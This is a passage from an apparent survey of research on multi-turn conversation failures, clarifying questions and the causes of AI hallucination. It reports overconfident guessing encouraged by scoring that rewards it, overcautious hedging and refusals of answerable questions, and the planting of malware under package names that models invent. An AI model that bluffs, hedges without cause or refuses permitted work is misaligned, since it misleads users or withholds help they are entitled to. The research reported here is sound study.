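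To check that splitting the instruction hadn't lost information, the researchers put all the pieces into a single message as a list, and models kept 95% of their original performance. The researchers also tried two repairs, in which the user repeated everything said so far either at every turn or only once, at the end. Average scores on four of the tasks were as follows.

| How the model received the request | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
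|---|---|---|
| Complete, in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All the pieces, in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, repeating earlier pieces | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One piece per turn, then all of them at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

The last row is the most informative. Its final message contains the whole request and would have scored 84 or 91 in a fresh conversation. The difference is the earlier conversation, including the model's own answers. Laban and colleagues found that models propose full solutions too early, fill gaps with assumptions and then build on their own wrong attempts. Long replies seem to make this worse because they contain more assumptions that the model can later mistake for things the user said. The practical advice for users is to ask the model to consolidate the requirements, then paste the result into a new conversation.

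Preference training can encourage models to answer early and write long replies, as the biscuit example and the research on length show. But Laban and colleagues did not test the same models before and after that training, so their results can't show that it caused the problem.

When a request is split over several turns, models score lower, and "LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation" attributes most of the fall to lost reliability. It defines aptitude as the 90th percentile of scores over ten runs of each conversation, and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Splitting the request lowered aptitude by 16% and raised unreliability by 112%, leaving good and bad runs of a typical request about 50 points apart. This definition of aptitude is generous, because on a task scored only right or wrong, a model that drops from ten successes in ten runs to two has lost no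 aptitude. Users get one run, so the average matters more to them.

Removing randomness from the choice of tokens helped little when instructions were split across turns. For GPT-4o, it cut unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8 points with complete instructions, but only from 41.0 to 31.8 with split instructions while the simulated user still varied. With randomness turned off for both the model and the simulated user, unreliability was still about 30 points. A difference of one token in an early turn can change the rest of the conversation.

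Models handle some conversations well. When the researchers gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini a document to translate two sentences at a time, the models did about as well as with the whole document at once, because new sentences don't change the translation of old ones. Many follow-up questions likewise leave earlier answers unchanged. A model can therefore answer a series of related questions well, as OpenAI claimed ChatGPT could, and still fail when a late message means it has to revise its earlier answers.

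### Lost ability or mismatched intent

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, offer a different explanation. They split a model's performance into recognising what the user intends and carrying it out:

P(reply | conversation) = Σ P(reply | intent) × P(intent | conversation)

where the sum runs over possible intentions. They argue that the ability to carry out a known intention stays the same in a long conversation, while recognising it gets harder because people leave things out. A short new message might mean that the user accepts the model's last answer and is moving on, or that the answer was wrong. Models tend to assume acceptance. Liu and colleagues also defend early answers as a rational response to training that rewards helpfulness and penalises evasion.

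Their remedy is a second model, a mediator, which rewrites the conversation as one complete request before the assistant sees it. The mediator follows a short list of rules that another model derived from a few failed conversations. They tested it on the four tasks with right and wrong answers. They presented the pieces of each request in a logical order, because a random order could have made some conversations artificially confusing.

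| Model | Complete request | In pieces | In pieces, with the mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

The newer models had the same problem as the older one. GPT-5.2 averaged about 91 on the four tasks when it got the complete request, but it did worse than GPT-4o-mini when the request came in pieces. DeepSeek's model lost a third of its score even though it writes out its reasoning before it answers. A memory system that stored and retrieved facts from the conversation raised GPT-4o-mini's score only from 53.6 to 56.5, so forgetting probably isn't the main cause.

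The mediator's success fits the idea that models misread the conversation more than they lose the ability to solve the task. But Liu and colleagues also say that larger models or better training alone can't close the gap, because the information needed to identify the user's intention is missing. That may be true of many real requests, but in this test the user has supplied every piece by the end, and a single message listing the pieces works almost as well as the original. The mediator also recovers some 20 points from the same conversation. Liu and colleagues describe the relative loss in the 2025 results as about 60% for every model, but that figure appears to be the share of performance the models kept.

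Later work suggests that the claim about training is wrong, at least for mathematics. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that several models lost at least 31% of their performance on split problems, and that training in which each model taught itself recovered 75–100% of the loss. The training made the smallest model's answers to complete requests somewhat worse. It carried over to other kinds of task with little adaptation.

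*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (September 2026) repeated the experiment with systems that search a collection of documents before they answer. Accuracy and reliability still fell, but for two reasons. Some systems did worse once the question was rewritten as a set of conversational clues, even when all the clues came in a single turn. Others found the right evidence but failed to use it across turns. At least one model kept nearly all of its single-turn performance, so the weakness is common among recent models but no longer universal.

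These tests all use artificial conversations, but *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) uses real patients' medical questions and their follow-ups. Every model scored lower on the follow-ups. Between the opening question and the next one, GPT-5 fell from 75.2 to 59.0 out of 100, and GPT-4o from 58.2 to 50.2. These drops are harder to explain, because the follow-up is a different question and may be more difficult. Laban and colleagues avoided this problem by giving models the same task in both forms.

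### Rewarding a reply for what happens next

The obvious remedy for a reward with too short a horizon is to let the conversation continue before judging the reply. Zhang and colleagues did this with factual questions to which different people had given different answers. Their model proposed several clarifying questions. Simulated users, each with a particular answer in mind, replied to each question, and the model then gave them its final answers. A clarifying question ranked higher if more of the simulated users got the answer they expected. The researchers trained the model on these rankings with DPO.

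The results are F1 scores, which here measure the overlap between the answers the system gave to different users and the answers those users wanted. The base models had 7 or 8 billion parameters.

| Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers at once | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, after imitating example questions | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, with questions ranked by an ordinary reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
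| Always asks, with questions ranked by their outcome | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Ranking by outcome scored 4 to 6 points higher than ranking with an ordinary reward model trained on 3.8 million single-turn comparisons. For Llama 3, ranking with the ordinary model was slightly worse than not ranking at all. This is good evidence that judgements of single messages are a poor way to tell useful questions from useless ones. It doesn't directly test whether such judgements favour answers over questions, because the reward model here only ranked questions against each other.

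Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, extended the idea to longer tasks: editing documents, writing code and solving mathematics problems. The reward for a reply m is the average value of the conversations that could follow it:

reward(m) = E[ R(conversation so far + m + future turns) ]

The reward R is the sum of task success and a language model's rating of how engaging the conversation was, minus a penalty for length. A simulated user continues the conversation from each candidate reply for a limited number of turns to estimate the average R. Looking two turns ahead gave a good balance between benefit and computation.

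One example illustrates the horizon problem. A user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply gives code that also converts the text to lower case and removes common words, which the user hadn't requested. The other asks what the user needs. A judge that scored only the next message for helpfulness preferred the code. A measure of task success gave both replies zero, since the code was wrong and the other reply contained none. Only the reward that accounted for later turns in the conversation clearly favoured asking.

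In simulated conversations, the best trained version of the 8-billion-parameter model solved 16.5% of the mathematics problems, compared with 11.0% for the original model and 12.5% for the original when instructed to ask questions. On code, the trained model scored 13.0%, the original 9.3%, and the original with the instruction 11.0%. These are sizeable relative gains from a low base. The trained model was also more concise, because it wrote less that the user would later reject.

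Besides simulation, another way to lengthen the horizon is to collect feedback on whole conversations. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) uses an algorithm called MTPO to train the model on comparisons between two complete conversations. A judgement of the whole conversation includes the benefit of a good question, but it doesn't show which turn helped, so the algorithm has to infer this from many conversations.

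*Regressing the Relative Future* (2024) makes the credit easier to assign. Its method, REFUEL, picks a random turn in a conversation, has the current model write two replies y and y′, and plays both conversations to the end. Everything before that turn is the same, so the difference between the final rewards reflects the choice of reply, plus some chance variation in how each conversation went. Training then fits

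log( π(y|s) / π_old(y|s) ) − log( π(y′|s) / π_old(y′|s) ) ≈ η × (final reward after y − final reward after y′)

where s is the conversation so far, π_old is the model before the update and η sets the size of the step. Suppose that asking about biscuits leads to a final reward of 0.9 and guessing leads to 0.6. With η = 1, the update aims to multiply the odds of asking over guessing by e^0.3, or about 1.35, and further rounds push the same way. The model also learns from conversations that it produced itself, errors included. *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey, lists several methods that adapt DPO to whole conversations in a similar spirit.

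REFUEL still needs something to score the completed conversations, and an ordinary reward model may do this badly. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MUSIC*, note that the usual preference data contain single exchanges or pairs of conversations that differ only in their last turn. They added 31,000 artificial pairs in which one assistant received hidden instructions to do worse at every turn. Gemini 1.5 Pro, acting as judge, preferred conversations whose replies were chosen by the resulting reward model to those chosen by a reward model trained without the extra data. Gemini had also written the artificial conversations, so the test may partly measure agreement with Gemini's own preferences.

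*INTERMT* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2025) collected people's ratings of conversations that mixed text and images, and its results give some reason to doubt AI judges. The judges agreed with people about 60% of the time on single turns and markedly less often on whole conversations. Reward models also learned people's preferences better from ratings of individual turns than from ratings of whole conversations. A whole conversation contains more of what matters to the user, but it is harder to judge and its ratings are noisier. Text-only conversations may be easier for AI judges, though this study didn't test them.

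### The cost of asking too often

A model that always asked clarifying questions would frustrate users. In the biscuit example, asking stops being worthwhile once more than 90% of users want the same kind. A good system has to recognise when not to ask, and this seems harder than learning to ask.

Wu and colleagues tested their model on questions about short passages, which it hadn't trained on. When the question was ambiguous, the model asked for clarification 53% of the time, compared with 15% for GPT-4o. When the question was clear, it answered directly 72% of the time, compared with 96% for GPT-4o. If both kinds of question are given equal weight, the new model chose correctly between asking and answering 63% of the time, and GPT-4o 56%. But if only one question in ten were ambiguous, GPT-4o would choose correctly 88% of the time and the new model 70%. Assuming both kinds of error are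 equally bad, the new model would do better only if more than about 38% of questions were ambiguous. Often the errors aren't equally bad, because a needless question takes a few seconds to answer, while a wrong guess about a medicine or a contract could do much more harm.

Zhang and colleagues tried to prevent needless questions by counting a tie as a win for the direct answer. The Llama 2 version that could choose whether to ask or answer asked 56% of the time. Its choices matched people's labels of which questions were ambiguous only 53.7% of the time, against 52.1% for choosing at random. It was better at recognising clear questions that it could already answer correctly, at 61.9% against 55.4%. Its F1 was 24.3, compared with 21.1 for always answering and 32.8 for always asking.

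A model can sometimes respond to an ambiguous request without asking a question or guessing what the user meant. If a user asks for a biscuit recipe, it can give the American recipe and say that British biscuits are different, or give both recipes if they are short. Zhang and colleagues mention answers that cover several interpretations as a direction for later work. Their system could only ask a question or give one answer, so their results may overstate how often a question is necessary.

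### What simulated users leave out

Nearly all of these results depend on a language model playing the user, and these simulated users are unusually good at answering questions. In Zhang and colleagues' study, they knew the final answer. The researchers discarded replies that contained it, but a reply could still contain a hint that a real person who didn't know the answer couldn't give. This may be why asking clarifying questions also improved Llama 3's score on unambiguous questions, from 31.2 to 42.9. The researchers take the improvement as a sign that clarifying questions are useful in general.

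Laban and colleagues' simulated user supplied the next piece of the request without complaining about wrong assumptions. A real person who saw "three hours" might say at once that the model had forgotten the melting. Real people also change their minds, leave out essential facts and give up. Laban and colleagues therefore think their simulation underestimates the problem. That is plausible, but a user who corrects mistakes early could also reduce the problem.

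Wu and colleagues tested their model by paying 201 participants to write a document with one of three assistants. Compared with the original model, the trained one raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4%. Participants also spent less time with it than with the third assistant, which was the original model instructed to ask questions. One participant criticised that third assistant for asking the same things "over and over", and another complained that the trained model had asked them to repeat information. Participants had agreed to at least eight turns and earned $10 for a conversation, so the study provides little evidence of how many questions people would tolerate if they could leave at any time.

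## Why the trained model still states falsehoods

Researchers use the term "hallucination" for a plausible statement that is false or unsupported. OpenAI admitted in 2022 that ChatGPT produced such statements and gave three reasons why this was hard to fix. First, reinforcement learning had no source of truth. Second, training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions that it could answer correctly. Third, demonstrations misled the model because the ideal answer depends on what the model knows, but trainers wrote answers based on what they knew themselves.

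"Knows" is shorthand here. Experimenters usually say that a model knows a fact if it gives the right answer to several different prompts asking for it.

All three reasons concern training done after the base model is built. But the base model already produces falsehoods, and would even if its training text contained no errors.

### Errors that start in the base model

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

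Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one that it hasn't seen. It has learned that a date comes next in such a sentence, and it supplies one. To show that errors like this follow from the training objective, Kalai and colleagues compare writing true statements with the easier task of sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. Any language model can do the sorting, by accepting the statements to which it gives a probability above some threshold. If it sorts badly, it must also generate errors. For a test made up half of valid statements and half of random errors, they prove that

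generation error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error rate − |V| / |E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid statements and |E| the number of plausible false ones. Their ratio is tiny for birthdays, since each person has 364 wrong dates. The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is at that threshold. Calibration is the match between confidence and how often one is right: if a weather forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on about 70% of the days for which she gave a 70% chance of rain. Next-token training should make δ small, because if it were large, simply rescaling the model's probabilities would reduce the loss.

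For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, the base model's error rate should be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If a fifth of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about a fifth of them wrong. The idea comes from Alan Turing, who used the things seen once in a sample to estimate how much remains unseen. The full theorem subtracts (35 + 6 ln N)/√N from this bound, where N is the number of training examples. That is 12 percentage points for a million examples and 1.5 for a hundred million, so the rule is useful only for very large collections.

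None of this makes hallucination inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that answers from a fixed database and otherwise says "I don't know" would never state a falsehood, though it would be a very poor model of language. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a seemingly opposite result by Xu and colleagues (2024), who proved that no language model can agree with a computable standard of truth on every input. The two results are compatible because the database program doesn't agree with that standard on every input either. It avoids false claims by abstaining. So a lot depends on whether further training can teach a model when to abstain.

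### When the trainer knows more than the model, or less

In a 2021 post, *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, Leo Gao explained why demonstrations are bad at teaching this. Behaviour cloning means imitating demonstrations.

Suppose that a trainer knows who the mayor of a small town is and writes "The mayor is Anna Berg". The base model has seen only scattered mentions of the town, and gives Berg a probability of 50%, a second name 30% and a third 20%. Over many such examples the trainer always writes a name and never "I don't know". The best imitation is therefore to write a name every time, choosing each as often as its probability suggests. Gao puts this in a formula:

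P(x) = Σ P(x | h) P(h)

where x is the text and h is the fact that the trainer knows and the model doesn't. Sampling x directly gives the same results as first picking h at random, according to the model's own probabilities, and then writing as if it had looked h up. The model names Berg half the time, and it sounds equally sure whichever name it picks.

This example is consistent with the claim that next-token training produces good calibration. The model assigns Berg a probability of 50%, and on questions of this kind, answers with that probability are right about half the time. But the user sees only a confident sentence, without the probability.

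Now suppose the model can answer a question that the trainer can't. Asked for the capital of an obscure district, the trainer writes "I'm not sure, but an atlas would tell you". The base model would have answered correctly 95% of the time. Imitating the trainer teaches the model to withhold that answer, and probably others that a typical trainer wouldn't know. Gao considers this less dangerous, though it wastes effort and could lead developers to underestimate the model. A model can have both faults, in different subjects.

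The mismatch can also be in skill. Gao imagines a person who may use a calculator but incurs a small penalty for doing so. A model that is worse at mental arithmetic will use the calculator too seldom if it copies how often the person uses it. Gao also stresses that the failure gives no warning. Developers can try to put everything the trainer knew into the prompt, but the model will fill in whatever they forget.

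John Schulman took up the argument in a 2023 talk reported by The Decoder. He treated the base model as a store of facts and fine-tuning as learning how to use them. A demonstration with the answer that *Star Wars* is science fiction teaches the model to give correct answers if it already contains that fact. But if the model lacks the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo, the demonstration "Solo" teaches it to answer even when it doesn't have the fact. A true demonstration can therefore encourage guessing, and trainers can't avoid writing such demonstrations because they can't see which facts the model contains.

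The same problem arises when developers train a small model on a larger one's answers, as many did after ChatGPT appeared. Schulman predicted that the small model would learn to follow instructions but also to hallucinate more. OpenAI gave ChatGPT's trainers model-written suggestions, which might have reduced hallucination if they came from a model that knew much the same facts as the one being trained. But trainers who corrected the suggestions would have brought back the mismatch between the answers and what the trained model knew.

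As a remedy, he proposed that demonstrations include some answers that express uncertainty, challenge a premise or admit an error, so that the model can produce such answers. Reinforcement learning would then teach it when to use them.

Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, made the stronger claim that training a model on questions it must answer from its own knowledge requires reinforcement learning. One reader replied that in the InstructGPT results the supervised models made things up less often than the models after reinforcement learning. Another answered that this was true only of the largest size. Neither point settles the matter, because those results (including the 21% for InstructGPT against 41% for GPT-3) come from tasks whose answers are in the prompt, and Goldberg had excluded such tasks because demonstrations teach them well. The argument therefore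 had little direct evidence behind it in 2023.

Readers also asked why a model wouldn't just learn that the film is called *Solo*, as it learned other facts in earlier training, when training can change all of its parameters. Researchers could test whether it does.

### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) asked Google's base model PaLM 2-S questions about people, places and works. For each question, they prompted the model with ten random sets of worked examples and sampled many answers. If the model never gave the right answer, they classed the fact as unknown. If its most probable answer was right with every set, they classed the fact as highly known, and if it was right with only some, as maybe known. They then fine-tuned the model on different mixtures of these facts and tested it on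 other questions.

| Facts in the fine-tuning data | All test questions, stopped early | All test questions, after 50 passes | Highly known facts, stopped early | Highly known facts, after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

The bottom right figure is the striking one. After 50 passes through unknown facts, the model got nearly half the questions wrong that it could reliably answer before. It learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the others, and the damage came as it learned them. A simple linear formula fitted the results well:

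accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (share of the data that is known and learned) − 8.3 × (share that is unknown and learned)

Stopping training after five to ten passes, when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, avoided most of the harm because the model had hardly learned the unknown facts by then. Removing those facts from the data also worked. More surprisingly, Gekhman and colleagues found that the maybe known facts made better training data than the highly known ones, because they taught the model to handle facts it was less certain about.

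These results fit Schulman's prediction, but they don't show that he was right about the mechanism. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) compared three explanations. The model might learn a general habit of answering without knowledge, as Gao and Schulman argued. It might also run out of room to store facts, or new facts might interfere with its representations of similar old ones.

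They first reproduced the effect in small open models, using 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. In the model with 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy on known facts outside the training data reached 93% as the model learned the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown facts. Accuracy didn't fall when the training data contained no unknown facts.

Kaplan and colleagues then trained models on varying numbers of invented facts, using either realistic names, such as the town of Bergadena, or random identifiers, such as Loc_fcfb42. After learning that Bergadena was in Greece, the model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. The random identifiers caused almost no forgetting, even with a million new facts. If the model had learned a general habit of guessing, both kinds of name should have caused similar damage, since both rewarded answers that the model had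 no basis for. If it had run short of capacity, the damage should have grown with the number of facts. They therefore favour interference as the explanation for the forgetting.

This is good evidence about why models lose facts they knew, but weaker evidence against Gao and Schulman. Kaplan and colleagues count an answer as a hallucination only if the model used to get that question right. Gao and Schulman were mainly worried about questions the model never could answer, where it ought to say that it doesn't know. Every training example in these experiments ended in an answer, including those with known facts, so all the models may have learned to answer every time. Testing this would require asking them about unfamiliar things and counting how often they abstained.

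Interference has a fairly simple remedy. Kaplan and colleagues saved a copy of the model after one pass through known facts, then penalised the model during further training when its output probabilities moved away from the copy's. This method, which closely resembles the KL penalty in InstructGPT, cut the loss of known facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts as it did without the penalty. Training only the attention layers, which carry information between tokens, also preserved old facts, but the model learned only 1% of the new ones.

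Ordinary instruction data did less harm. After standard fine-tuning on 15,000 examples from a public collection called Alpaca, accuracy on known facts ended 7.4 points below the best that any version reached, compared with 1.7 points when training included the penalty. But standard fine-tuning left accuracy only 2.6 points below the base model's. Mixed demonstrations like OpenAI's probably make a model lose some of its knowledge, but far less than in the bottom row of the table.

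### A reward that can't look anything up

Reinforcement learning could in principle correct errors learned through imitation. Gao notes that an overconfident model earns less reward than a calibrated one if the reward measures the right thing, but OpenAI complained in 2022 that its reward didn't. InstructGPT's reward model scored answers without checking them against any source, and it was so much smaller than the largest InstructGPT model that it very likely stored fewer facts.

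"No source of truth" is an exaggeration if taken literally. InstructGPT's trainers could mark an answer as containing invented information, and the reward model learned from people who knew many facts. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that training on preferences reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. An ordinary trainer is most likely to recognise those falsehoods, but will miss an invented birthday or case citation without looking it up.

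As an invented example, suppose the model can either guess or say "I don't know", and its guesses on some type of question are right 30% of the time. Trainers who check the facts choose the guess only when it is right. Trainers who don't check always choose the guess, because it looks more helpful. If 40% of trainers check, they will prefer the guess in 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 72%, of comparisons overall. A reward model that can't tell good guesses from bad ones will then score guessing 0.94 points above abstaining. More than 71% of trainers would have to check before abstaining scored higher.

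Even if trainers check every answer, training still rewards guessing over admitting uncertainty whenever the guess is right more than half the time. That threshold is reasonable for a quiz but far too low for a drug dose. It is 50% because rankings record which answer is better but not by how much. According to The Decoder, Schulman thought the model needed this missing information to learn when to express uncertainty.

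The problem is worse in long answers. Schulman observed that these are rarely completely wrong, but mix true and false statements or contain one mistake in a hundred lines of code. If an answer makes twenty independent claims and each has a 95% chance of being true, the whole answer has only a 36% chance of being correct. The trainer usually compares two answers that are both partly wrong, and the reward model gives each a single score that doesn't show where the errors are.

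Trainers may also simply like confidence. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that people often prefer fluent, confident answers to hedged ones, that reward models inherit the preference, and that using language models as judges makes it stronger. (How persuasive answers mislead raters is a subject for a later section.)

### What caution costs

OpenAI told InstructGPT's trainers to prefer cautious answers. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that the result was impossible to predict accurately because it depended on too many factors, such as the size of the cannonball and the distance to the pumpkin. It then listed several possible outcomes, from knocking the pumpkin over to obliterating it. The researchers thought the pumpkin would very likely explode. They suspected that the hedging came partly from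 their instructions to reward openness about uncertainty. Trainers may have rewarded answers that hedged, and the reward model then learned to favor hedging for its own sake.

The reward can push a model towards bluffing or hedging, depending on which trainers prefer. Either way, the model learns a tone, but hedges are useful only if they appear on the questions it is likely to get wrong. ChatGPT's hedges often seem not to have done so. According to OpenAI's post, it could claim not to know an answer, then give it correctly when the question was slightly reworded.

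To illustrate the trade-off OpenAI described, suppose a model would get 70 of 100 questions right. If it learns to decline 20 of them regardless of whether it would get them right, it will on average avoid 6 errors but lose 14 correct answers. The answers it still gives will be no more reliable than before, with 70% correct on average.

A model whose confidence exactly matched its chance of being right could do much better, but it would still lose some correct answers by declining questions. If it declines ten questions on which it is 60% confident, it avoids four errors and loses six correct answers on average. The problem OpenAI gives as its second reason therefore comes partly from faulty training and partly from a tradeoff that no training can remove. Whether the model should decline such questions depends on how much harm an error does.

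The base model's confidence is a surprisingly good guide to whether its answers are right, at least on tests. Kalai and colleagues reprint two charts from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 that compare the model's confidence on multiple-choice questions with how often it was right. The base model was well calibrated, and the model after reinforcement learning was noticeably less so. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites work from 2022 in which larger models were reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions and could also assess their own answers.

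The charts don't show that human feedback made GPT-4 less truthful. Training can improve a model's answers while destroying a usable measure of its confidence. Suppose that, on a set of questions with two options, the base model gives the likelier option 70% and is right 70% of the time. If the reward is 1 for a correct choice and 0 for a wrong one, the likelier option has an average reward of 0.7 and the other 0.3. By the formula for the best policy with β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of picking the likelier option by e⁴, or about 55, so the model now picks it 99% of the time. Its score rises from 58% to about 70%, the most it can get, but its probabilities no longer reflect that it is wrong on three questions in ten. Unless the model also learns to put its doubts into words, the user has neither usable probabilities nor a stated warning that an answer may be wrong.

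Later research suggests that the problem persisted. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* describes models as systematically overestimating how likely they are to be correct.

### Exams that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues blame much of the remaining falsehood on the tests developers use to judge their models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. A model that guesses when unsure will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits its uncertainty, even though most people would rather use the second one.

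"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines ten popular tests, in subjects from graduate-level science to repairing software. Nine mark answers right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers from 1 to 10, but its instructions may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a hallucination. According to the paper, adding a few special tests for hallucination won't help much as long as the widely reported tests reward guessing.

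Their proposal is to state a confidence target in the question itself. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. For a target of 75% the penalty is 3. (The paper prints 2, but its own formula gives 3, and a penalty of 2 would set the bar at 67%.) At 60% confidence, answering is worth

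0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6

so the model should abstain. At 80% it is worth

0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2

so the model should answer. At exactly 75% the two options are equal. Ordinary grading has a target of zero, which means that any guess is worth making.

Several Indian entrance examinations penalize wrong answers, and the American SAT once did. Kalai and colleagues add that the question should state the penalty, and that the best-known tests of language models should adopt this practice. When the penalty is stated, one model can do best under every penalty by adjusting how readily it guesses. Otherwise, a model that often declines to answer will win under one penalty and a model that guesses more will win under another, and developers will argue about which penalty is fair.

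The argument about incentives is convincing but limited. In his talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala calls the paper he co-wrote "entirely theoretical". It includes no experiment that trains a model under the new grading. Test scores also affect a model only if its developer trains on similar questions or uses the scores to choose between versions, and the paper counts tests without examining how developers use them. ChatGPT in 2022 learned from people's comparisons of conversations, so tests are probably a minor part of the explanation for its falsehoods. They should matter more for later models, which developers train heavily on problems that a program can mark.

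Stating the target isn't enough by itself either, because a model has to learn what such an instruction requires. DeepSeek-V3 gave three wrong dates for the birthday question, even though the prompt included the instruction to respond only if it knew.

### Rewards for abstaining, and answers the model can check

The same arithmetic works as a reward during training. Goldberg had suggested something like it in 2023, with a high reward for a correct answer, a fairly low one for abstaining and a strongly negative one for an error. If the three values are R, a and −w, a model whose chance of being right is p gains by answering when

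p > (a + w) / (R + w)

With R = 1, a = 0 and w = 3, the target is again 75%. With a credit of 0.25 for abstaining and a penalty of 1, it falls to 62.5%. A developer can thus choose how confident the model must be before it answers, which comparisons don't allow.

Goldberg also saw two practical difficulties. A model that never writes "I don't know" can't be rewarded for it, so developers may first have to teach the phrase with demonstrations. The model may then overuse it, since abstaining, like refusing, needs no knowledge. Under the 75% rule, a model that always abstains scores zero, which is more than it would score by answering everything and being right 70% of the time. To score above zero, it has to pick out questions it can answer correctly more than 75% of the time.

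Rewarding factual accuracy requires a way to tell which answers are correct. Goldberg proposed having a trainer write a reference answer, letting the model write its own, and using a second model to judge whether the two mean the same thing. Demonstrations then serve as a basis for reward, so the trained model no longer has to imitate their wording. It loses reward when it makes up something that the reference contradicts. The method depends on the reference being right, and a long answer will usually contain claims that the reference doesn't mention.

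Another approach is to let the model look up facts. Schulman regarded looking up and citing sources as part of the solution, and Sparrow's search had a similar purpose. A model that finds a reliable page about a birthday no longer has to guess, but if it finds nothing, it has the same problem as before. Kalai and colleagues say their analysis also covers models that search and models that write out their reasoning. Reasoning can't supply a fact like somebody's birthday, but it helps when the model can work out the answer. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while R1, a reasoning model from the same company, got it right by spelling out the word.

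### Invented software packages in 2026

Programmers build on packages, pieces of ready-made code that anyone can download by name from a public registry. Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. These hallucinations are unusually easy to count, because anyone can check whether a name is in the registry.

In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave five models about 40,000 programming questions each in April 2026 and checked the packages they named against the live registries. Churilov counted every response without usable code as a refusal. The last column of the table is calculated from the two before it.

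| Model | Invented names, share of package mentions | Responses with an invented name | Refusals | Invented names, share of responses that weren't refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% | 2.3% | 1.3% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1% | 2.8% | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.8% | 3.4% | 8.1% | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.8% | 2.7% | 2.0% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.0% | 2.2% | 31.5% | 3.1% |

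GPT-5.4-mini has the lowest hallucination rate per response but the highest per package mentioned. Its rate per response is low largely because it produced no usable code for almost a third of the questions, so hallucination rates should be reported alongside refusal rates.

In an earlier study of the same questions, Spracklen and colleagues found that in 2024 invented names made up an average of 5.2% of package mentions for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. The lowest rate was GPT-4 Turbo's, at 3.6%. The one open model in the new test did about as well as the commercial ones, but the best of the five models did no better than GPT-4 Turbo. Churilov ran GPT-5.4-mini with minimal reasoning and the two Claude models without extended reasoning, and more reasoning might have lowered their rates. The figures also don't measure how often these models get history or medicine wrong. Still,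 invented package names should be among the easier hallucinations to train away, because a program can easily check whether each package exists.

Spracklen and other colleagues have since used the registry in this way, as a source of truth for training a model to stop inventing names. Churilov repeats their warning that an attacker can corrupt the registry. Anyone can register a name that models tend to invent and put harmful code behind it, and the package then appears in the registry as one that exists. People registered about 1% of the invented names within six months, and at least 23 of the names that models suggested had hosted malware at some point.

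## Challenging false premises

Some of the falsehoods in a conversation come from the user. Someone who asks "How old is the king of France?" assumes that France has a king, and a model that replies "65" confirms the mistake. Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025), in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, use this example to explain two terms from linguistics. A presupposition is something a sentence takes for granted, here through the word "the", and accommodation means going along with it. People accommodate presuppositions all the time, and it rarely matters. For example, when a colleague mentions that her sister is visiting, listeners simply accept that she has a sister. But accommodating a false presupposition gives the speaker reason to think that the listener believes it too.

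Several other kinds of message look similar but need a different reply.

| Message | What it is | A good reply |
|---|---|---|
| How old is the king of France? | A question with a false premise | France has no king |
| France has a king. | A false statement | No, it's a republic |
| What was Louis XVI thinking about at noon on his tenth birthday? | An unanswerable question | Nobody knows |
| Suppose France still had a king. Where would he live? | An invitation to pretend | Perhaps at Versailles |

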